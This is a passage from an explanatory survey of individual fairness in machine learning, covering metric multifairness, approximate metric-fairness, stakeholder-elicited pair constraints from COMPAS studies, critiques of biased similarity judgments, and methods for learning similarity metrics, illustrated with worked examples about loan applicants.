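An average condition still protects many individual pairs when the people in a set are similar. If a set has an average distance of 0.02 and the tolerance is 0.03, multifairness limits the average gap in the set to 0.05. If more than a quarter of the pairs had gaps above 0.2, the average would exceed 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. So at least 75 per cent of the pairs have a gap of at most 0.2, which is within their own distance plus 0.2.

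This is Markov's inequality, and it holds in general. If the average distance in S is ε, then for any p between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − p of the pairs in S satisfy

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) + (ε + τ)/p.

The result is weaker than it may look. An extra gap of 0.2 is ten times the average distance in the set, and with a gap of 0.1 the result would cover only half of the pairs. Ana and Ben, whose scores differ by 0.23, could belong to this set and still not be protected, because up to 21 per cent of its pairs can have gaps that large. In as many as 5 per cent of the pairs, one person could score 0 and the other 1.

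Large gaps are less likely to go undetected when the sets overlap. Suppose the large gaps all involve applicants with short credit histories. If C includes a set of pairs in which one person has a short history and the other a long one, and the panel finds the people in each pair similar, then the average gap in that set must also be small. Unfairness can persist only if it is spread thinly across the sets or follows a pattern that no set in C matches.

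### Finding accurate scores

The bank also wants accurate predictions. Kim and colleagues give an algorithm for linear models, which score people by a weighted sum of their features. Products of features can serve as extra features, so the models can also follow curves. For each set S, the residual is the average gap minus the average distance, and multifairness requires it to be at most τ. The algorithm, called switching subgradient descent, alternates between reducing residuals and improving predictions:

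1. Start with any permitted weights, and use the panel's scores to estimate the average distance in every set. These distances do not depend on the weights, so the panel's work is finished.
2. In each round, estimate the average gap in every set under the current weights, and subtract the average distance to get the residual.
3. If some set has an estimated residual above 4τ/5, change the weights slightly in a direction that narrows its gaps. One random pair from the set is enough to choose a direction that is right on average.
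4. If no set does, save the current weights, then change them slightly in a direction that reduces prediction error, using one past applicant whose outcome the bank has on record.
5. If either kind of step pushes a weight outside its permitted range, move it back to the edge of the range.
6. After the last round, average all the saved weights and use the result.

The estimated residuals must be accurate to within τ/5. Every saved set of weights then has true residuals of at most 4τ/5 + τ/5 = τ. The average of these weights also has true residuals of at most τ, because the residual of an average is never higher than the average of the residuals.

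The algorithm also cannot use all its steps to repair violations. Let w* be the most accurate weights that satisfy every condition with no tolerance. Apart from random noise, each step in response to a violation brings the weights closer to w* by at least a fixed amount, so only a limited number of such steps can occur before the weights satisfy the conditions. By the end, the prediction loss is at most a constant multiple of τ above the loss of w*.

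The same procedure can adjust existing scores. Each applicant's score becomes a separate weight, and the prediction error becomes the squared difference from the original scores. If Ana and Ben are the random pair from a violated set, a step lowers Ana's score and raises Ben's by the same small amount. The bank doesn't need the original training data or access to the model. Kim and colleagues imagine an advertising platform applying this procedure to the targeting rules that advertisers submit, since a hostile advertiser would not adopt a fairness condition voluntarily. The adjusted scores apply only to people in the pool, whereas a linear model with multifair weights can score new applicants.

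### How many judgments the panel must make

The panel must score enough pairs to estimate the average distance in every set at once. Leaving aside constants, smaller logarithmic factors and the permitted chance of failure, the number is

log|C| / (γτ²),

where |C| is the number of sets. Each part has a simple origin. Estimating one average to within τ takes about 1/τ² scores. Only a share γ of the sampled pairs may fall in a given set, so the panel has to score 1/γ times as many. The logarithm appears because the chance of a badly wrong average falls exponentially as scores accumulate, so a modest number of extra scores keeps a million averages accurate at the same time.

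Simple descriptions of people can produce a million sets. With 23 yes-or-no features, there are 1,012 ways to describe a person by two of them, such as "owns a home and has no late payments". Choosing one description for each member of a pair gives 1,024,144 sets. If every feature applies to half of the applicants and the features are independent, each set contains a sixteenth of all pairs, or 6.25 per cent. For a million sets, γ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives about 27,600 judgments.

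The constants greatly increase the number of scores needed. The algorithm needs residuals accurate to within τ/5, and cutting the error to a fifth takes 25 times as many scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, the algorithm needs about 21,900 scores per set if distances lie between 0 and 1 and the bank accepts a 5 per cent chance of failure. If 5 per cent of the sample falls in each set, the panel has to score about 438,000 pairs. At a minute each, that takes 7,300 hours, not much less than scoring every pair in a pool of a thousand people.

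Sampling saves work when the population is larger. A million applicants form about 500 billion pairs, but the panel still needs to score only 438,000. Going from a million sets to a trillion of the same size only doubles the number of judgments. Smaller sets require more. If each description used three features instead of two, the smallest sets would hold only a sixty-fourth of the pairs, and the number of judgments would rise about five and a half times. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of judgments.

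### Limits on data and computing time

A stronger condition would cover every set that contains at least a share γ of the pairs, not just the sets listed in advance. Kim and colleagues show that a learner with no knowledge of the metric cannot generally meet this condition with a fixed number of judgments. For some collections C, any algorithm that guarantees multifairness either needs a number of random judgments that grows at least in proportion to log|C| or makes predictions that are hardly better than they would be with no judgments.

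The proof uses a metric that depends on a hidden rule. The rule marks a person if an odd number of certain attributes apply to them, and the panel puts marked people at distance 0 from everybody in a second group. With 20 attributes there are about a million possible rules, each with its own comparison set. A judgment can rule out at most half of the remaining rules, so finding the right one takes at least 20 judgments. A learner that stops earlier has to protect the comparison sets of several rules at once, which makes it treat people as similar when they are not. This bound shows that nobody can remove the dependence on log|C|. But 20 is far below 27,600, so the bound does not show that the formula is close to the true requirement for particular values of γ and τ.

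Computing time is a more serious obstacle. The number of rounds does not depend on the number of sets, but in every round the algorithm searches all of them for a violation. This is feasible for a million sets but not for 2^100, even though, by the formula, 2^100 sets require only five times as many judgments.

Kim and colleagues show how to avoid searching through C when it has a convenient structure. They label each pair with its gap minus its distance, so that a violated set is one that picks out pairs with high labels. Finding such a set is a standard task in learning theory called agnostic learning, which means finding the rule in a given class that best fits the labels, even though no rule may fit them perfectly. An efficient method for that task can replace the search through C. This approach requires some additional judgments and gives a weaker guarantee about accuracy, because the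 model is compared with the best model that is fair on whatever larger family of sets the method uses. Agnostic learning is hard in general, although Kim and colleagues cite work in which heuristics did well with linear rules.

No method can be fast for every collection and metric if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes that they exist. The proof again uses two groups. Without a fairness condition, the best score is 0.5 for everyone in the smaller group and 1 for everyone in the larger one. The metric marks about half of the smaller group, placing marked people at distance 0 from the larger group and unmarked people at distance 1. If the marks are random, every set in C has an average distance of about 0.5, so the fairness condition allows the best scores. If one of the rules behind C produced the marks, the set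 for that rule has an average distance of 0, and the marked people must score close to 1, which raises the loss. A fast learner that was both fair and accurate could therefore distinguish marks made by a rule from random ones. One-way functions can be used to build collections of rules for which no efficient algorithm can do this.

This result rules out running times polynomial in log|C|. Kim and colleagues add that "stronger cryptographic assumptions" would imply a running time of at least |C|^α for some constant α above zero, which is not much better than searching all the sets. One well-known assumption of this general kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted in October 2026. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions, takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI published one refutation, and Anthropic's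 *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another.

The refutation does not overturn the |C|^α bound, which assumes instead that breaking certain pseudorandom functions takes time exponential in the length of their secret key. An attacker could write the search for the key as a 3-SAT problem, but every intermediate step of the function's computation would add variables. The new algorithms save too little time to make up for this, unless the problem has hardly more variables than the key has bits. The blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the same reason why OpenAI's algorithm offers nothing new for other hard problems such as Subset Sum. The bound therefore still depends on an assumption that nobody has proved or refuted. The result from one-way functions assumes only that some functions cannot be reversed in polynomial time, and the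 new algorithms take far longer than polynomial time. They also make no practical difference. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

How much unfairness a realistic list of sets would catch is an open empirical question. Kim and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and leave experiments to future work. No later experiment with metric multifairness appears to have been published.

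### Fairness for people outside the training data

In *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, Rothblum and Yona (2018) assume instead that the learner knows the metric completely. They ask whether a predictor that is fair to the people in its training data will also be fair to new people from the same population.

A random sample may not be enough if fairness means satisfying the Lipschitz condition on every pair. Suppose one applicant in a thousand belongs to some group. A random training sample of 500 people has a 61 per cent chance of including none of them. In that case, a predictor that treats the whole group badly would look perfectly fair on the sample.

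Rothblum and Yona therefore allow a small share of violations. A predictor h satisfies approximate metric-fairness if, for two people drawn at random from the population,

Pr[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + τ ] ≤ α.

With α = 0.01, the predictions for at most 1 per cent of pairs may differ by more than the pair's distance plus the tolerance. So no more than 10 per cent of people can be in violation with more than 10 per cent of the population, since otherwise more than 1 per cent of pairs would be in violation. This protects every sufficiently large group, whether or not anyone listed it, but small groups can lose all protection. A group that makes up 0.5 per cent of the population appears in just under 1 per cent of pairs, so the predictor may treat its members unfairly relative to everyone else.

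This weaker condition does carry over to new people. To test it, Rothblum and Yona divide the training sample into pairs, with each person in only one, so that the pairs are independent. If the class of predictors is too limited to fit random noise, then with enough people, every predictor in it that satisfies the condition on these pairs also comes close to satisfying it on the population. Because this holds for the whole class at once, the learner can safely choose a predictor after looking at the data. Halving the margins allowed on both α and τ multiplies the required sample size by 16.

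For linear models, Rothblum and Yona make the search efficient by limiting the average amount by which pairs exceed their permitted distance, instead of counting violations. If that average is at most 0.001, at most 1 per cent of pairs can exceed their distance by more than 0.1. However, the learner is guaranteed to match only predictors that meet a much stricter fairness condition than its own.

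Rothblum and Yona assume a fully known metric, but their learner uses distances only for the separate training pairs, so a panel could supply them. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) presents multifairness as the way to drop the assumption of a known metric, and it is still needed, partly because a panel's answers can be noisy. Suppose the true distance between two people is 0.2, their scores differ by 0.2, and panellists answer 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. Over many such pairs, the answers average 0.2, so the multifairness residual is correctly zero. Rothblum and Yona's learner would find an excess of 0.2 in four pairs out of five and none in the fifth, for an average of 0.16. It would push the scores together, and lose accuracy, to correct violations that do not exist.

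Requiring perfect fairness can force a fast learner to be inaccurate even when the metric is known. Rothblum and Yona construct a population in which each person may have a hidden twin, at distance 0 but with the opposite true outcome. If one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm can detect whether the twins exist, even with the full description of the metric. A fast learner that must never violate the Lipschitz condition therefore has to predict as if they do, and its error is close to that of random guessing even when there are no twins and a perfectly accurate linear rule would be fair. Approximate metric-fairness avoids this problem because each person has at most one twin, so twins make up a negligible share of all pairs. A predictor can give one twin in every such pair a score of 1 and the other a score of 0, and still satisfy the approximate condition.

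## Asking people which pairs deserve equal treatment

Kim and colleagues' panel has to state distances, which few people are used to doing. Jung and colleagues instead ask judges how a system should treat one person relative to another. In the first version of their framework, *Eliciting and Enforcing Subjective Individual Fairness* (2019), judges could only demand equal treatment for a pair. A later version also let them demand that one person be treated at least as well as the other. Jung and colleagues don't assume that the answers reflect a metric, and they allow contradictory answers, whether from one person or several.

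Asking about pairs can also be defended on principle. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that definitions of fairness should rest on comparisons, and that finite evidence should be enough to show any failure of individual fairness. An objection to the treatment of Ana and Ben is finite evidence, since it involves only two people and their scores.

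### From answers to constraints

A stakeholder who looks at Ana and Ben can give one of four answers. Each answer becomes a set of limits on the score h, with the same tolerance γ for every pair.

| Answer | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Ana and Ben deserve the same treatment | h(Ana) − h(Ben) ≤ γ and h(Ben) − h(Ana) ≤ γ |
| Ana should do at least as well as Ben | h(Ben) − h(Ana) ≤ γ |
| Ben should do at least as well as Ana | h(Ana) − h(Ben) ≤ γ |
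| No constraint | none |

The learner then looks for the most accurate predictor that meets two conditions:

h(i) − h(j) ≤ γ + α(i, j) for every ordered pair (i, j)

average of w(i, j) × α(i, j) over the ordered pairs that stakeholders saw ≤ η

Here α(i, j) is the amount by which the pair may exceed its tolerance, and w(i, j) is the share of stakeholders who want j to do at least as well as i. So γ limits the gap in each pair, and η limits the average excess above γ.

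If η is 0, the learner must satisfy every constraint that any stakeholder holds, and the weights have no effect. If η is positive, the learner can violate some constraints, and violating one that few people hold counts less toward the limit.

In a tennis example from Jung and colleagues, half of the stakeholders think Serena Williams should be treated at least as well as James Blake, 70 per cent think she should be treated at least as well as John McEnroe, and nobody wants any other constraint. A classifier gives Williams the good outcome with probability 0.5, Blake with 0.8 and McEnroe with 0.9. Three players make six ordered pairs, so with γ = 0 the average excess is (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4)/6, or about 0.072, which is above a limit of η = 0.07.

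Adding a fourth player for whom nobody wants a constraint would double the number of ordered pairs to twelve and halve the average to 0.036. The classifier would then pass, even though it treated Williams the same as before. A value of η therefore means little without the list of pairs it applies to.

### A game between a classifier and a price-setter

Jung and colleagues find the predictor by simulating a game between two players. The first sets a penalty for breaking each constraint, and the second chooses a classifier that assigns yes or no to each person. In every round, the first player raises the penalties for constraints that the last classifier broke and lowers them for those it met by a margin. The second player then chooses the classifier with the lowest total of prediction errors and penalties. The final predictor picks one of the classifiers from all the rounds at random, so a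 person's score is the share of rounds in which the classifier assigned them a yes.

Giving each constraint a weight turns demands about pairs into losses for individuals. If Ben must do at least as well as Ana and this constraint has weight λ, the loss from approving Ana rises by λ and the loss from approving Ben falls by λ. Each person then has one loss for a yes and another for a no, and finding the classifier with the lowest total loss is a standard learning task.

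Suppose again that Ana repaid and Ben defaulted, and that one stakeholder wants Ben to do at least as well as Ana, with γ = 0.05 and η = 0. In the first round the penalty weight on the gap is zero, so the classifier approves Ana and refuses Ben. It makes no errors, but the gap is 1, so the weight starts to rise. With two people, each wrong decision adds 1/2 to the average error. Once the weight passes 1/2, the reverse classifier, which refuses Ana and approves Ben, has the lowest sum of error and weighted gap. It more than satisfies the constraint, so the weight falls again. Over many rounds, the first classifier appears about 52.5 per cent of the time and the second 47.5 per cent. The scores settle near 0.525 for Ana and 0.475 for Ben, and the average loss is 0.475, the lowest possible for a gap of 0.05.

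If η is above zero, a second penalty applies to using up the allowance for excess. This penalty rises while the average excess is above η. The learner excuses a violation when the penalty for excusing it is smaller than the penalty for violating the constraint, so it tends to excuse the demands that few stakeholders hold.

For 5,829 people, the formula that Jung and colleagues prove guarantees that, after about 9.2 million rounds, the error is within 0.1 of the minimum and both the pair limits and the average limit hold to within 0.05. The guarantee assumes that the second player finds the best classifier every time, which is hard even for linear rules. In practice, they used a fast heuristic that isn't guaranteed to find the best classifier, and the results settled within 1,000 rounds.

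### Pairs nobody was asked about

The learner produces a rule that can score both the people in the file and new people. Jung and colleagues prove that if the people and the judged pairs are drawn at random, and the class of rules is not too rich, the average excess over all pairs in the population will be close to the average over the judged pairs. The same weights apply, so each pair counts according to the share of stakeholders who would want the constraint if asked. Halving the permitted difference between the two averages requires about 16 times as many people.

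This guarantee limits the average excess, not the excess for any particular pair. Suppose the average excess in the population is at most 0.01 and stakeholders are unanimous about every pair. At most 2 per cent of ordered pairs can then exceed their tolerance by more than 0.5, but Ana may be the lower-scoring person in many of them. In a population of 1,000 people, only 0.1 per cent of ordered pairs limit how far somebody else may score above her. If the bank refused her with certainty and approved everybody else, and every stakeholder thought she deserved the same treatment as the others, the average excess would still be at most 0.001.

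Setting η to 0 removes the excess on the judged pairs but does not change the learner's guarantee for the other pairs. Metric multifairness protects small groups better because it limits the average gap in each of many sets of pairs, but it lets a small gap in one pair offset a large gap in another. This cannot happen in Jung and colleagues' average, because a pair within its tolerance counts as zero.

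### What 43 students asked for

In the COMPAS study by Jung and colleagues, the 43 undergraduates each judged 50 pairs of defendants, saying only whether the two should be treated equally, so the study did not use the one-sided answers. The learner fitted a separate model for each student to the actual reoffending of all 5,829 defendants, with the pairs that student said should be treated equally as constraints. The researchers set η to 0 and varied γ from 0, where both members of a constrained pair must have the same score, to 1, where the constraints have no effect.

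Without constraints, the model's error rate was 0.32. In the worst case, the error rises in a straight line to 0.5 as γ falls to 0, because any learner can replace a growing share of the model's predictions with coin flips, which shrinks all the gaps at the same rate. Some students' constraints produced a straight line or nearly one. Others allowed a large reduction in γ with only a slight increase in error, and the rest were spread between these extremes.

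Students who chose more pairs tended to cause more error, with a correlation of about 0.69 at γ = 0.3. But among those who chose about 16 pairs, the error still varied by nearly 8 percentage points, out of a possible range of 18. The number of chosen pairs in which one defendant reoffended and the other did not was less strongly correlated with error, at 0.49, although one would expect these to be the pairs that increase error.

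The students together chose 1,432 pairs, two-thirds of those they saw. Enforcing all of them gave the worst-case line. Jung and colleagues then set γ to 0 and relaxed η, so that the learner could choose which constraints to ignore. Its error returned to the unconstrained level of 0.32 when the average constraint was violated by about 25 per cent. They take this to mean, roughly, that a quarter of the constraints account for all the difficulty.

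That reading is exact if the most accurate model is a single yes-or-no classifier, because every gap is then 0 or 1. In that case, the model already treated three-quarters of the chosen pairs equally without any constraint, and the whole rise in error came from the other 360 or so. For comparison, a classifier that labels half of the defendants high-risk would give different labels to the two people in half of all random pairs.

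The type of model also contributed to the loss of accuracy. The 1,432 pairs contain at most 2,864 different defendants, so at least 2,965 were not in any pair. A method that could score each defendant separately would have kept its accuracy on them. The study used linear rules, which apply the same weights to everyone, so a constraint based on the students' judgment of one pair changes many other scores, including those of defendants the students never saw.

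These results are for the models' training data, and the students had no personal stake in the decisions. The study shows how much harder some people's demands can be to meet than others', but not what defendants or their communities would ask for.

### Inferring similarity from risk ratings

Asking people about one pair at a time yields judgments on few pairs. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) instead collected ratings of individual defendants, partly because organizations often already have such ratings on record. They recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed the attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. Each participant used a five-point scale to rate how likely each of 200 defendants was to reoffend within two years, and said whether each should get bail.

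Two of the three learning methods they tried treat defendants with the same rating as similar. A participant who rates 200 people therefore classifies 19,900 pairs, while a student in the study by Jung and colleagues judged 50. The third method uses triplets, in which a defendant rated 2 counts as closer to one rated 3 than to one rated 5. All three produce a Mahalanobis distance, which uses a matrix to weight the differences between two people's features. The researchers fitted the matrix to 140 defendants and tested it on the other 60, repeating this ten times with different splits.

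The learned distances ordered triplets clearly better than plain distance between features did, but were only slightly better at predicting a defendant's rating from the ratings of the nearest neighbours. The researchers also trained the triplet method on the COMPAS tool's own scores. When the two scores in a comparison had to differ by more than 4 points out of 10, plain distance got 35 per cent of triplets wrong and the learned distance got 30 or 31 per cent wrong. With no minimum difference, plain distance got 40 per cent wrong and the learned distance 38 or 39 per cent, but this improvement was smaller than the variation between repetitions.

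A more basic problem is that these ratings measure expected reoffending. Participants gained ten cents for each bail decision that matched what the defendant later did and lost ten cents for each that did not, which rewarded accurate prediction whether or not they thought the outcome fair. The learned distance therefore places defendants close together if former jurors think they are about equally likely to reoffend. This ties fairness to prediction, as Gillen and colleagues warned.

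Participants also disagreed about what treatment a given level of risk deserved. On average, they would have granted bail to 18.9 per cent of the defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, but one participant would have granted it to 76.5 per cent of them and others to none.

### Asking separately about similarity and score gaps

Shah asked one panel about similarity and another about acceptable score gaps. The ten annotators on the first panel saw each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal history. These descriptions omitted race, but the task's heading named the population, African-American or Caucasian. The annotators then answered, "Should a risk assessment system treat these two defendants similarly?"

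If the annotators called half of the pairs similar, their kappas of 0.549 and 0.512 mean that any two of them agreed on about 77 and 76 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Shah resolves disagreements by majority vote and counts a tie as "not similar", so a pair needs six votes out of ten to be protected. In the strictest version of Jung and colleagues' method, one vote would be enough.

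Shah then fits a distance formula to the majority votes and uses it to find more similar pairs for the second study. In that study, thirty Black respondents judged pairs of African-American defendants and thirty white respondents judged pairs of Caucasian defendants. Each judged 200 pairs, for 12,000 judgments in all. The cards showed both defendants' risk scores and the gap between them, and respondents said whether the gap was acceptable.

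| | Black respondents | White respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap that a respondent is as likely to accept as to reject | 0.039 | 0.063 |
| Median cut-off below which a respondent accepts at least 90 per cent of gaps | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| Range of that cut-off for the middle half of respondents | 0.020 to 0.100 | 0.035 to 0.178 |
| Share of all displayed gaps accepted | 42% | 50% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.40 | 0.43 |

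The white panel's medians are about 0.025 higher, but this does not establish a difference between the populations. A bootstrap interval, which estimates how much the result might vary with other respondents, puts the difference in the 90 per cent cut-offs between −0.035 and 0.075. Even a clear difference could have come from the cases instead of the people judging them, because the panels judged different defendants.

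The typical respondent in either panel would reject the gap of 0.23 between Ana and Ben. The medians are also far below the γ of 0.3 at which Jung and colleagues compared their students. For a student whose constraints give the worst-case line, the error is about 0.45 at γ = 0.3 and 0.49 at γ = 0.05. If people with such demanding lists of pairs also accept only small gaps, a linear model that satisfies them will predict hardly better than a coin flip.

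Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, also found that lay people set tighter limits on unfairness than experts usually apply. One common expert standard allows a difference of up to 10 per cent between groups. The 26 participants, who took part in a credit-rating exercise, varied widely in the limits they set, and some preferred to design their own measures of fairness. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) follows this up with 18 people who created their own criteria for credit rating.

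People can also be much more permissive of unequal treatment. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, showed 234 participants 14 pairs of Maryland defendants whom a similarity formula rated highly similar. A model had labelled one member of each pair low-risk and the other high-risk. Participants judged the opposite labels fair in 54 to 58 per cent of their answers, depending on which features they saw.

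The wording of the task may explain much of the contrast. Shah told respondents that the two defendants' similarity was already settled, and the cards showed the size of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues' participants could look for differences themselves. In one pair, both defendants had 15 previous arrests, but the one labeled low-risk had one conviction and the one labeled high-risk had two. Some people may have thought the second conviction justified the high-risk label. A panel that must accept someone else's judgment of similarity may therefore report smaller tolerances than one that can question it.

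### When judges share a bias

A larger panel reduces the effect of careless answers, but not of errors that everyone shares. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) argues that judgments of similarity are likely to contain such errors, because people have biases about race and gender, often without knowing it. A fairness rule based on their answers could reinforce the discrimination it was meant to prevent.

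Suppose judges undervalue Ana's record because of her background. They may answer "no constraint" when comparing her with an equally strong applicant, which leaves the model free to score her lower. They may also call her equal to a much weaker applicant, which can pull her score down. If all the judges make the same mistake, the method treats it as a unanimous demand. Kappa would be high despite the mistake, because it measures only agreement.

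Fleisher also argues that people must decide which differences are fair to consider before they can judge similarity. In one example, a university counts a white applicant with an SAT score of 1400 and a Black applicant with 1250 as similar, because the test may be biased and Black applicants typically have less access to preparation for it. Whether this is right is a moral question that the two applicants' files cannot answer. Jung and colleagues accept this in a way, since they ask people directly what treatment is fair and call the resulting standard subjective. But their method cannot identify biased answers because it treats every answer as a valid demand.

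One precaution is to hide race from the judges, as Shah did. This makes it harder for them to use race against a defendant, but it would also prevent them from making the allowance in the SAT example. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether showing race changes people's answers. Participants who saw race called the opposite labels fair 55.9 per cent of the time, compared with 54.0 per cent for those who saw only criminal history, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seeing race could still bias answers without changing the overall rate. It might make people more willing to accept a high-risk label for Black defendants and less willing to accept one for white defendants, and the two effects could cancel out.

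Some participants also explained their answers. In 11 of the 13 explanations that mentioned race, they called the labels unfair and disregarded race. In 41 of the 66 that mentioned age, they used age to justify the labels, often arguing that a younger person is more likely to reoffend. These comments were voluntary and include only reasons that participants were aware of and willing to give.

One defense of human panels is that the systems they would correct may be no better. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier study by Dressel and Farid, which concluded that COMPAS predictions were no more accurate or fair than those of people recruited online. This is a reason not to trust COMPAS over a panel, but a standard of fairness should be better than the system it is used to judge.

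Fleisher's remedy is to combine individual fairness with statistical comparisons between groups, which can expose a bias that is visible only across many decisions. Jung and colleagues' algorithm can enforce both kinds of condition at once. Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that individual and group fairness are not fundamentally in conflict. It is possible to satisfy both conditions, because a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction meets the pair constraints and has the same error rates for every group among people with the same true outcome. However, each added condition may reduce accuracy. Group comparisons can reveal a problem, but they do not identify which judgments are biased.

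In the student study, the difference in false positive rates between Caucasian and African-American defendants tended to shrink as the constraints were enforced more strictly. The false positive rate is the share of people who were labelled high-risk among those who did not reoffend. This is weak evidence that the students were unbiased, because pulling scores together tends to reduce differences between groups whichever pairs the students choose. If everyone has the same score, the differences disappear.

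Fleisher notes that moral philosophers also rely on fallible intuitions, which they test against general principles, revising whichever seems less secure. A panel could do the same. If its answers allowed a large gap in treatment between two groups, it could revisit the pairs with one person from each group and either change its answers or defend them.

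## Estimating the whole similarity measure from a limited number of questions

Jung and colleagues' method turns each answer into a constraint on one pair, without estimating how the judges would see other pairs. A bank could instead use the answers to estimate the similarity metric, then apply the estimate to every pair, including those nobody has compared. Ilvento adds that the public can scrutinize an explicit metric and that several organizations can share it.

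### A formula with few unknowns

Estimating a distance for every pair from a few answers requires some assumption about how distances are related. The most common one is that the metric is a Mahalanobis distance:

d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)].

Here x and y list the two people's features, and K is a square table of weights with one row and one column per feature. With two features, income and debt, the squared distance is

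K₁₁ × (income gap)² + 2K₁₂ × (income gap) × (debt gap) + K₂₂ × (debt gap)².

Suppose both features are in units of $10,000, with K₁₁ = 0.01, K₁₂ = −0.02 and K₂₂ = 0.04. Two applicants who differ only by 2 units of income are 0.2 apart. If the higher earner also owes 1 unit more, their distance is zero, because the extra income offsets the extra debt.

The table is symmetric, so with 10 features it contains 55 free numbers, regardless of how many applicants there are. If judges could state distances exactly, their answers for 55 suitably varied pairs would determine the distances for all other pairs.

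The number is smaller still if only a few combinations of features matter. In the example, the distance depends on a single combination, 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt. The rank of K is the number of such combinations. With 20 features, a table of rank 3 has 57 free numbers, compared with 210 for an unrestricted one.

### How errors in the estimate affect fairness

Let d̂ be the estimated metric, and suppose it is within ε of the true distance d for every pair. If the bank's scores h satisfy the Lipschitz condition under d̂, then

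|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ d̂(x, y) ≤ d(x, y) + ε.

The scores are therefore fair under the true metric with a slack of ε. If Ana and Ben are truly 0.05 apart and ε is 0.03, their scores can differ by at most 0.08.

The argument requires only that d̂ is never more than ε too high. As Ilvento points out, the bank can therefore remove the slack by subtracting ε from every estimated distance and replacing negative results with zero. However, some distances may then be as much as 2ε too low, and any two people whose estimated distance was ε or less must get the same score. When many applicants are close together, chains of such pairs can force many of them to a single score.

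Theorems about Mahalanobis distances usually bound the error in K, not the error in d. If the error in K is at most η in the standard matrix norm, the squared distance between two people is wrong by at most η times the squared length of their feature difference. Suppose that length is 1 and η is 0.01. A true distance of 0.5 has a square of 0.25, so the estimate is at most √0.26, or about 0.51. But a true distance of 0 could be estimated as √0.01, or 0.1. The same error in K can therefore cause the largest errors in d for the most similar pairs, which individual fairness is mainly meant to protect.

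### Measuring from reference people

Ilvento assumes only that the metric satisfies the triangle inequality, not that it follows a particular formula. The method starts from one reference person, say Mia, and estimates the distance between any two others as the difference between their distances from her. This estimate requires only each person's distance from Mia, and the triangle inequality ensures that it never exceeds the true distance.

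Most of the questions can be comparisons. In a pool of 1,000, about 9,000 triplet queries of the form "Is Mia more similar to Ana or to Ben?" are enough to sort the other 999 people by their distance from Mia. The panel can then use a binary search, which halves the remaining list at each step, to find where the sorted list passes distances of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Each of these nine thresholds takes at most 10 numerical answers, so the panel states at most 90 distances instead of 999.

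Each person's distance from Mia is rounded down to the nearest threshold. This rounding can overstate the distance between two people by up to 0.1. If Ana is 0.40 from Mia and Ben is 0.39 from her, their distances round down to 0.4 and 0.3, which makes Ana and Ben look 0.1 apart when they may be only 0.01 apart.

A more serious weakness is that two people equally far from Mia get an estimated distance of zero, even if they have nothing in common. Ilvento addresses this by using several reference people and taking the largest of the resulting estimates. The panel can merge the sorted lists into one by answering quad queries, such as "Is Ana closer to Mia than Ben is to Carl?" With five reference people, sorting takes about 45,000 triplet queries and merging takes roughly 12,000 quad queries, but the panel still gives at most 117 numerical answers.

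An estimate can fall short by up to twice the distance from the reference person to the nearer member of the pair, so the choice of reference people matters. If the bank knows too little about the metric to choose them well, it can draw them at random, but the guarantee is then weak. In Ilvento's illustration, 31 per cent of people each have at least 4 per cent of the population within a distance of 0.1. For a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula then gives 156 reference people, which means about 1.4 million triplet queries in a pool of 1,000. Even for pairs that include one of those 31 per cent, estimates could be 0.6 too low. Ilvento aims to show that the approach can work in general, not to minimise the number of questions, and the actual estimates may be much better than these limits.

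Judges may also be unable to separate distances that are nearly equal. Ilvento's second version of the method lets them answer "too close to call" and allows for small errors in the distances they state. The number of numerical answers then no longer grows with the size of the pool, because people whom the judges can't tell apart share one answer. But if stated distances can be off by 0.05, an estimate can be too high by as much as 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from every estimate would prevent overestimates, but it would also require equal scores for every pair with an estimate of 0.2 or less.

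To handle new applicants, the method trains a separate classifier for each reference person and distance threshold. Each classifier predicts from an applicant's features whether the applicant is within that distance of the reference person. Ilvento assumes that these predictions can be learned, so the features must contain the information that judges use, even though the metric has no set formula. The results are all theorems, and Ilvento leaves experiments to later work.

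### Learning from groups and labelled pairs

*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) fits Mahalanobis distances to simpler kinds of evidence. It calls two examples comparable if they differ only in ways irrelevant to the task.

Their first method, FACE, starts from groups of comparable examples. Whatever varies most within such a group should be irrelevant, so the method finds the directions of greatest variation and gives them no weight. If a group contained equally qualified applicants whose files differed mainly in a combination of features linked to gender, the learned distance would not depend on that combination.

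This works only if the groups are well chosen. If the applicants in a group also differ in their qualifications, FACE may treat some of that difference as irrelevant. Mukherjee and colleagues prove an error bound with two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 over the square root of the number of examples. The other, which more data does not reduce, is 1/(s − 1), where s is the strength of the irrelevant variation relative to everything else that varies within the group. If s is 5, this part is 0.25, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1.

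The second method, EXPLORE, uses pairs that somebody has labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that the probability of the label "comparable" is

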